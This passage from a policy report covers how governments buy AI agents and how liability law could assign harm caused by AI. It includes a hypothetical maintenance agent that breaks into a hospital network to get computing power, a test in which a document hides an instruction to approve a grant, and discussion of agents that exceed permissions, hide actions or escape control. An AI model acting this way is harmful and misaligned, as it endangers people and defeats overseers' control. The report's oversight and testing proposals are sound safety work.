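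The 2026 version covers agents and sets the risk level automatically. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that an assessment could take under half an hour, when some had taken days. The speed matters because an agency should repeat the assessment whenever an agent gets a new model or new permissions. With six model changes a year, three-day assessments would take 18 working days, and half-hour ones would take three hours. Staff may learn which answers produce a low rating, so somebody outside the department should check a sample of assessments. When the framework launched, Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* listed procurement guidance among the parts that officials still had to expand.

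### What vendors tell their customers

Once a city knows how risky a purchase is, it usually asks the vendor for information. San José found companies hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data, and staff in other governments had the same problem. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work on the problem together, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Their group, the GovAI Coalition, published its first shared forms in March 2024 and now has more than 600 member organisations.

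The coalition's best-known form is the FactSheet, which has 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. It also shares a standard vendor agreement, an incident response plan and an impact assessment form. A town without a technology lawyer can use all of these for free.

The completed forms are disappointing. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Twenty-one of the vendors reported no performance results, and 22 disclosed almost nothing about their training data. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for. Several answered the performance question with marketing figures, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. One wrote only that updates happened "frequently", which wouldn't help a city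 that needs to know when its agent will change.

Vendors had several reasons for this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so some companies treat them as advertising. Vendors also worry that competitors will read their answers in the registry or get them through a public records request. Many vendors build on another company's model and don't know how that company trained it.

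Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which makes their criticism more convincing. They still think the FactSheet is a good way to start a conversation with a vendor, but they advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on it alone.

Neither study measured whether vendors changed their products because of a form. Some city employees told Johnson and colleagues that their purchasing process had let them reject a bad product or negotiate safeguards. So vendors sometimes respond to a buyer who asks follow-up questions and might refuse to buy, but there is little evidence that the form alone has much effect.

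Making the forms compulsory would help a little. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that states require a fact sheet before they award or renew a contract. California's prison department already warns bidders that missing answers may disqualify them or void the contract, in the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2025). A penalty can fix a blank answer, but it can't make a company describe a model that its own supplier hasn't released yet. The city should ask questions that the vendor can answer:

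- Which model does the agent use, and who can change it?
- How much warning does the developer give you?
- What can the agent alter, spend or delete?
- How do we stop it without calling you?

### California's order of March 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom tried to get more out of vendors' statements with Executive Order N-5-26, which he signed on 30 March 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would have to explain its policies and safeguards in at least three areas:

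- illegal content, such as sexual images of children;
- models with harmful bias;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance.

Newsom also told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, California's agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. His third instruction was to recommend reforms that would keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

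The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), described the order as legally modest because it called only for recommendations. These were due by 28 July, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*. The state doesn't appear to have published any recommendations or adopted a certification. Newsom's September order on frontier AI mentioned the March order but no resulting certification. Officials may have met the deadline privately, since they only had to report to Newsom.

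The state justifies the order by arguing that public purchasing is "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" to shape the market. The California Governor's Office added in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* that the federal government was dismantling its own contracting standards, so California had to set stricter ones. A commentary in Bloomberg Government, *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, went further, claiming that the order finally made AI guardrails enforceable.

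The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that the order doesn't define terms such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy". The order also has no threshold for passing and no appeal for companies that fail. A tool that summarises meeting notes would face the same criteria as one that predicts crime, even though Newsom had vetoed the 2024 safety bill partly for ignoring such differences. R Street also complained that he had bypassed the legislature, and that a state security officer can't see the classified intelligence behind a federal designation.

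R Street is right that California shouldn't apply one standard to every product, and the state could avoid this by sorting purchases by risk, as New South Wales does. The complaint about definitions was premature, because the departments still had time to write them. Both R Street and Bloomberg Government treated the order as though it already imposed standards, but it only started work on them.

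Neither side discussed agents. A company could have excellent policies in all three areas and still sell the city a grants agent that pays the wrong people after a model change. Newsom allowed the departments to add other areas, and agents that exceed their permissions should be one of them.

### Testing the agent and watching it afterwards

Cities often have to sign a contract before they can try the product. Before signing, officials usually see a demonstration by the vendor's sales staff. Johnson and colleagues found that contracts were often not renegotiated, and several employees regretted the terms after a system caused harm. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might make things up.

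For an agent, the city should require a trial in a copy of its systems, with invented applicants and no real money. Some test applications should contain a trap, such as an attached document with a hidden instruction to approve the grant. The city should also collect, say, 200 old applications whose correct outcomes it knows, and rerun the agent on them after every model change.

If the agent got 190 of the 200 right at first, it would usually get between 184 and 196 the next time through normal variation alone. A score of 180 after an update would be a good reason to stop and investigate, but 187 would be very little evidence of a change.

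The test is much worse at detecting rare disasters. If the agent makes no improper payments in 200 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of tries. With 600 applications a year, that would be nine improper payments. So the city also needs a hard limit on what the agent can spend. A limit of 20 payments a day, each no more than $2,000, would cap the daily loss at $40,000.

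Governments usually do little to monitor AI after launch. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated all 50 states and Washington, D.C. on a four-step scale, from "early" to "advanced". For measuring the results of their AI, 29 of the 51 were at the lowest step and none was at the top. They were further ahead with pilots, where only 10 were at the lowest step. These ratings are rough because they rest mostly on public documents. They are also inconsistent for New York, whose piloting is "advanced" in the report's text but two steps lower in its table.

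A government that doesn't measure results won't notice when an update makes its AI worse. A city that uses an AI agent should therefore log everything the agent does and have an employee check a random sample each week. It also has to decide who may stop the agent. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, recommends that contracts name the office with authority to pause, correct or end a system. Otherwise, an employee who sees strange payments on a Friday evening might wait until Monday for permission to stop the agent.

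### Getting out of the contract

Some government AI contracts last a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A ten-year contract signed in December 2016, almost six years before ChatGPT's release, would be ending now. For an AI agent, a one-year contract with an option to renew is much safer.

It is also harder to stop using an agent after it has done the work for a while. The city has to shut down the agent's accounts, cancel its passwords and get its own records back in a form that other software can read. The bigger problem is that if the two employees who used to process grants have moved to other jobs, the city may keep a bad agent because nobody remembers how to do the work.

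### Five terms for a contract

Researchers have already listed many useful terms. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) covers notice of changes in behaviour and approval of model updates. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) adds events that should trigger a pause or a return to the previous version, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) includes help with the transition when a contract ends. For the grants agent, a city could put them in plain words like this:

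1. The supplier will tell us at least 30 days before it changes the model, and will keep the old version running until we have tested the new one. If an urgent security fix can't wait, the supplier will tell us within 24 hours.
2. The supplier will report to us within 72 hours if the agent exceeds its permissions, leaks data or hides what it has done. This includes incidents at other customers that could also happen here. If somebody could get hurt, the limit is 24 hours.
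3. The agent may do only what is on the attached list. It will use its own account, and it can't give itself or anyone else more access. A named employee must approve any payment above $2,000 and any deletion of records.
4. We can stop the agent at any time without the supplier's help. We will test this before launch and every three months, while the agent is in the middle of a task. The agent passes if it stops within five minutes and leaves no payment half finished.
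5. We will keep written instructions for doing the work without AI, and staff will do it that way for one day every six months. The supplier will give us our records in a common format whenever we ask, and for 90 days after the contract ends.

A small city could get most of these terms. The third and fourth depend largely on settings in the city's own systems, so a vendor that refused them would be one to avoid. The fifth mainly takes staff time. With two employees, it takes four working days a year, which is a small commitment for the protection it gives, even for a city that is short of staff.

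The first term is harder because the vendor doesn't control the model. Developers commonly sell dated versions to other companies and announce when they will retire them, so a vendor can often stay on one version for months. The city could realistically get the vendor to promise to do that and to pass on any notice from the developer. It couldn't expect a developer to keep an old model available for a $60,000 contract.

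Under the second term, the vendor would probably agree to report what happens in the city's own systems. Reports of problems at other customers are the hardest to get, because companies don't want to publicize their failures. They would also be among the most valuable, because California's frontier law gives state agencies no right to such warnings. A large state should ask for these reports even if a small city can't get them.

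None of these terms will apply if an employee buys an agent with a payment card and accepts the vendor's standard conditions. So the cheapest improvement for many cities would be to require a review before anyone buys software that can spend money or change records, whatever the software's price. Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had already set up separate AI reviews, which can cover free and cheap tools.

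### How much buying power a state has

California doesn't seem to publish a total for its spending on AI. As a rough estimate, a $30-a-month subscription for each of the state government's 240,000 or so employees outside its universities would cost $86 million a year. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion.

| Buyer | Employees | Yearly cost at $360 each | Share of $13 billion |
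|---|---|---|---|
| Small city | 500 | $180,000 | 0.001% |
| California | 240,000 | $86 million | 0.7% |
| 600 coalition members with 2,000 employees each | 1.2 million | $432 million | 3.3% |

Even if California spent five times as much because agents did more work, its share would be only 3.3%. The real shares are probably lower, because the leading developers have grown quickly since 2025 and a state would divide its money among several of them. No developer would redesign a frontier model to keep 0.7% of its revenue.

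A government contract can matter much more to a small vendor. The nine vendor employees Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed all worked for companies with 200 people or fewer. If the company selling the grants agent earns $3 million a year, the city's $60,000 is 2% of its revenue, a larger share than California would account for at OpenAI. Cities have more influence over the companies that decide what an agent may do than over those that make the model.

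### Why copied terms can matter more than money

Shared terms can still influence large companies because some cost almost nothing to extend to other customers. Once a developer has built a system for warning California 30 days before a model change, it can email the same warning to every other customer. A term that requires developers to keep an old model running is much less likely to spread, because doing so for each customer is expensive.

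Pooled contracts also spread terms. Cities often "piggyback", or buy under a contract that another government has already negotiated. Johnson and colleagues found that these cities often didn't renegotiate, so they got no new AI terms of their own. But if the original contract contains good terms, piggybacking gives a town of 500 employees the terms that a much larger buyer negotiated. California already has a statewide contract for AI office tools that local governments can use, with procedures for each level of risk, according to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology Shared Services Procurement Process for GenAI*. Adding the five terms to that contract would probably do more good than sending them to every city.

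Many people expect California's standards to spread beyond the state. An article in The Government Contractor (2026) predicted that the state's requirements would probably affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, makes a similar claim for its own rules in its *Annual Report 2025*, arguing that businesses find it easier to apply California's higher standards to everyone. But the agency is praising its own work, and privacy rules are law, while a contract binds only the company that signs it. A developer could also sell a separate government edition with better terms and change nothing for other customers.

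Even a government edition would help cities if they all asked for the same terms, which they currently don't. Most of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study planned to pick whichever of the coalition's terms seemed most important to them, so a vendor may face a different list in every city and can treat each term as negotiable. The coalition could choose a few core terms, perhaps notice of model changes and a tested way to stop an agent, and ask its members not to sign contracts without them.

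## Assigning liability for harm done by AI

A purchasing contract protects only the government that signs it. A person without a contract who is hurt by an AI agent has to rely on liability law, which determines when others must compensate them.

Suppose a frontier developer rents out an agent for overnight server maintenance, and a small IT company uses it on its clients' machines. The agent runs short of computing power and breaks into a Sacramento hospital's network to get more. The patient monitors go down for 40 minutes, and nobody notices that a woman has stopped breathing normally. She survives with brain damage, and her medical costs and lost earnings come to $2 million.

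### One patient and three kinds of claim

Most injury claims are for negligence. The patient would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done, that this caused her injury, and what the injury cost. The duty is probably the easiest of these to prove. According to a California Senate analysis of an AI liability bill, people and companies are generally liable for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care".

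Proving carelessness is much harder, because the developer has the test results and monitoring logs. Her lawyers can demand them once the case is under way, but they would need an expensive expert to interpret them. She couldn't get the developer's risk reports from the state through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, as the North Dakota Legislature's staff point out. The developer's published safety framework would help her more, because a company that broke its own promises looks careless.

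California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own. The remaining defences are causation, foreseeability and shared fault, according to Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*. The developer could still argue that nobody could have predicted such a break-in, though that is harder after this year's hacking incidents. It could also blame the hospital for using out-of-date software.

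In a product liability claim, a developer can be liable for a defective agent however careful it was. A design is usually defective if a reasonable, safer design was available. California law is more favorable to injured people than most states' law, because once the patient shows that the design caused her injury, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. But she would first have to convince the court that software running on somebody else's servers is a "product". If the hospital were in Charlotte, she would have to prove negligence, because North Carolina's legislature has ruled out strict liability for defective products.

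Under full strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. It applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. American courts have kept the list of such activities short, and she would have to persuade a judge to add AI to it.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | The developer's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and loss | "We took the care that other developers take" |
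| Product liability | The agent was a product, it was defective, and the defect caused her loss | "An agent is a service", or "no safer design was practical" |
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the kind of harm that makes it so | "Running an agent isn't like blasting" |

She could sue the IT company too, but it may have very little money.

### Where a region can change these rules

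American states and Canadian provinces can change the rules for all three kinds of claim, unless Congress or the Canadian Parliament overrides them. Elsewhere, a regional government may control the rules for one kind but not another.

| Government | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Yes, under its own law of "delict" | No, Westminster decides |
| Wales | Only as part of a law on a devolved subject, such as health | No |
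| Australian states | Yes, each has its own legislation | Only jointly, through the shared consumer law |
| German *Länder* | No, the federal civil code covers it | No |
| Catalonia and other Spanish regions with their own civil law | Only at the edges | No |
| Other Spanish regions | No | No |

Scotland has more power to assign liability for harm done by AI than its AI strategy suggests. A Scottish bill that made developers liable for defective models would probably fail in court. A bill aimed at whoever runs an agent would have a better chance, and Scots law already makes the keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable. Catalonia has much less power and can't write its own rules for AI developers. Its civil code does give an injured person three years to sue, compared with one under Spain's general code, which helps when it takes months to find out that an AI agent caused an accident.

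The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states may not make its rules stricter or looser, so their regions may not either.

### Choices for a legislature

Nearly every option that lawmakers discuss for AI liability already exists somewhere as a law or a bill.

| Choice | Example | Status in December 2026 |
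|---|---|---|
| No "the AI did it" excuse | California's AB 316 | In force |
| Liability for undisclosed AI | Utah's AI Policy Act | In force until July 2027 |
| Strict liability for certain harms | Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 | Held in committee in 2025 |
| Presumption against a company that broke safety rules | EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to new products from this month |
| Protection from suits for certified developers | First version of California's SB 813 | Apparently dropped before the bill passed |
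| Compulsory insurance | California's rules for driverless cars | In force |
| Criminal liability | A California bill on models that escape human control | Filed on 7 December |

Utah's 2024 act makes companies liable when AI that they haven't properly disclosed breaks consumer protection law. According to the North Dakota Legislature, lawmakers revised the act in 2025 and extended it through 1 July 2027, so the session that opens in January is the normal chance to renew it. The act could help when a sales chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund. It wouldn't help the patient in Sacramento, because she wasn't a customer. Texas's 2025 law wouldn't help her much either, because it bans AI that encourages harm only if the developer intended it to do so.

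Rhode Island's bill would have made developers of advanced models pay for injuries to people who weren't using the AI, such as this patient, if the AI did something that would make a human liable. The patient would not need to know what happened inside the company. SB 53 contains a similar test. In the text that the AGORA database reproduces, its definition of a catastrophe includes certain acts that would be crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The main objection to Rhode Island's bill is that a developer would pay even when it had taken every known precaution. Otherwise, though, the patient pays, and she can do nothing to make the next model safer. Illinois's AI Cabinet is studying strict liability, and Rhode Island's bill would be a good starting point.

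A presumption of fault is a smaller step. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the injured person shows that it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the company won't hand over relevant evidence. Under a similar general rule in California, courts presume negligence when someone breaks a law designed to prevent the injury that followed. That rule may not work well with SB 53, because SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own plans, which can be vague. A state with specific safety rules would benefit more from a presumption, and could add one in a single sentence.

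Protection from suits gives companies a reason to accept outside checks. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The version that reached the governor in 2026 dealt mainly with the assessors. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Dropping the defence was probably right, because a certificate describes a model on the day of the test and developers update models often. A developer can still show a jury its certificate as evidence of care.

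Compulsory insurance ensures that there is some money to pay victims. California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof that they can pay. That amount would cover harm to a single patient but only 0.5% of a $1 billion accident. Nuclear power is a better model for larger disasters. US federal law requires reactor owners to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they would all contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion. Insurers may also refuse to cover unsafe developers, which would give states a safety check at no charge. But insurers are nervous about AI, and since January 2026 those in the US have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business policies. If a state required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban frontier AI, so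 it should first ask insurers what they would cover.

The California bill on criminal liability, which Focal News reported on, hasn't had a hearing yet. White lists developer liability among the subjects of the bills that Attorney General Rob Bonta backs, and may be referring to the same bill.

The threat of prison might deter an executive more than a fine would. But criminal penalties for companies can be small. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a California wildfire that its power line had started. The fine was about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

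A criminal law could also discourage reporting. AB 1, the California bill that would strengthen SB 53, would require developers to report a loss-of-control incident within 24 hours, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. An engineer who thinks the report could be used to convict her will want to consult a lawyer before writing it. Lawmakers could avoid this by prosecuting only people who hide an escape or ignore known warnings, and by protecting anyone who reports an escape promptly.

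### What a fine deters and what damages would add

California's lawmakers have mostly chosen fines over damages. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have held large companies liable for harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). Its replacement, SB 53, lost its own liability provisions before becoming law, according to the full headline of Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

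SB 53's largest fine, $1 million, is 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that the law sets as its threshold for a financial catastrophe. A company that caused such a disaster without breaking the law would not be fined.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and better monitoring would halve that chance for $3 million a year. The monitoring is worth buying because it would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year (0.5% of $1 billion). Whether the developer buys it depends on how much the developer would have to pay after an accident.

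| What the company would pay | Average saving from monitoring, per year | Worth $3 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine | $5,000 | No |
| All of the damage, every time | $5 million | Yes |
| All of the damage, but victims win only half their cases | $2.5 million | No |
| Everything it owns, which is $200 million | $1 million | No |
| Nothing, because nobody is left to sue | $0 | No |

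A real company would also consider its reputation, its staff and its conscience, so it would behave better than the table suggests. But as the first two rows show, full liability still gives a developer a thousand times as much financial reason to prevent the accident as the fine does.

The problem in the third row is fairly easy to fix, because a court could double the damages in the cases that victims win. The fourth is harder, because a company can't pay more than it has and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing wildfire claims of around $30 billion. Although it was one of the largest utilities in the country, fire victims received only about 70% of their approved claims. A start-up with rented computers and few assets would leave victims much less. AB 1 would put its strictest duties on developers that spend more than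 $100 million a year on frontier research, including some that could never pay for a catastrophe.

Liability is least useful against the worst cases of loss of control. If an AI system that nobody could control killed most of humanity, the developer would never be taken to court. Liability is also weak against smaller disasters that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurers, because they couldn't pay for all the harm. If a $10 billion accident would bankrupt a developer that cared only about money, it would treat that accident and the end of the world as equally bad.

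### Charging for risks that nobody could pay for

Courts can't collect damages after an uninsurable disaster, but some smaller accidents will come from the same kinds of failure. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts add punitive damages in those smaller cases to charge the developer for the larger risk it took. Punitive damages are money beyond the victim's loss, and courts normally award them to punish malice or something close to it. Weil would drop that requirement and combine the charge with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

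The amount comes from a short calculation:

extra damages = (chance of the disaster × damage that nobody could pay) ÷ chance of a smaller case reaching court

Suppose that releasing the maintenance agent created a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster with $1 trillion of damage that the developer couldn't pay for, and a 5% chance of a smaller accident like the one in Sacramento. The disaster risk would cost the public $10 million on average. The court would divide that by 0.05 and add the resulting $200 million to the patient's $2 million. Before release, the developer would therefore face a 5% chance of paying the extra $200 million, or $10 million on average, which matches the disaster risk it was creating.

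US Supreme Court rulings are a serious obstacle. The Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's actual damages would be constitutional, and this award is a hundred times the actual damages. If it were cut to nine times, the patient would get $18 million in punitive damages and the developer's average charge would fall to $0.9 million, less than a tenth of the intended amount. The Court has also said that juries may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case. Supporters can point to a 1993 decision that upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's conduct could have done far more harm. A statute that set out the formula in advance would also give companies fair warning, one of the Court's main concerns. A state that tried this should still expect years of litigation.

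Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If they settled on 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the extra damages would be $2 billion, a large difference to rest on a jury's reading of conflicting expert testimony. But courts now award no damages for this risk, which in effect estimates it at zero, and that is almost certainly too low. Weil has argued that liability at least leaves the search for precautions to developers, who know their systems best, while a regulator would have to work out those precautions in advance.

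More basically, the idea works only if a smaller accident happens first. If a model behaved well until it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, no patient in Sacramento would ever sue. Developers might also settle the small cases quietly, although a patient with a good claim to $202 million would not settle cheaply.

Some details are up to the states. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud to get punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule. The state also bars insurers from paying punitive damages, which would undermine Weil's insurance requirement. A state could also take part of the award, since it may seem odd for one patient to collect $200 million for a risk to everyone. Oregon already takes 70% of punitive awards for public purposes, and a state could spend its share on emergency planning.

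Weil's proposal is the best available answer to the problem in the last row of the table, but it is a poor choice for a state's first bill. A state that starts with strict liability and insurance would get most of the benefit for accidents whose damages companies can pay, with much less legal risk.

### The first cases

Courts are already deciding some of these questions, mostly in cases about chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to call the chatbot's output speech. The judge also treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled in January 2026, before a verdict.

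The ruling is encouraging for the patient in Sacramento, because breaking into a hospital is much less like speech than a conversation is. But it came from one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor models during testing and that its agents had then hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to White. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of disclosing the episode too late. A win for the state could help establish how carefully a laboratory must contain its agents, and injured people could use that standard in their own cases.

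Hugging Face would have a harder time than the patient if it sued for negligence. California's courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and in 2019 the state's supreme court refused them to businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby. The same rule could apply to a hacked company with no broken equipment, or to a city that had to close its offices for a week. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to make any new liability law cover the costs of cleaning up after an AI agent.

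### Whether Congress will block these claims

No federal law currently stops people from bringing injury claims over AI under state law, but several proposals would limit those claims. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress prevent states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish certain information about it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the same year, would instead create a federal right to sue over defective AI.

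The FRONTIER Act would restrict injury claims less, because it preserves general laws that aren't aimed at AI. The patient's negligence claim would almost certainly survive. A statute like Rhode Island's is more at risk because it applies only to AI, though liability isn't one of the three areas in which the bill bars state regulation. The effect of the Senate's September draft is harder to judge because it would override state AI laws more broadly.

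A few words in such a bill can decide whether people can sue under state law. Federal law bars states from adding their own "requirements" for certain medical devices, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that state injury claims count as such requirements. A man whose heart catheter had burst during surgery could not sue under state law, because federal regulators had approved the device. A year later the Court allowed a similar claim over a prescription drug, because Congress hadn't written such a ban for drugs. Governors who want their residents to be able to sue should therefore ask Congress for a sentence stating that the federal law does not affect state claims for injury, death and property damage, including claims under laws written for AI.
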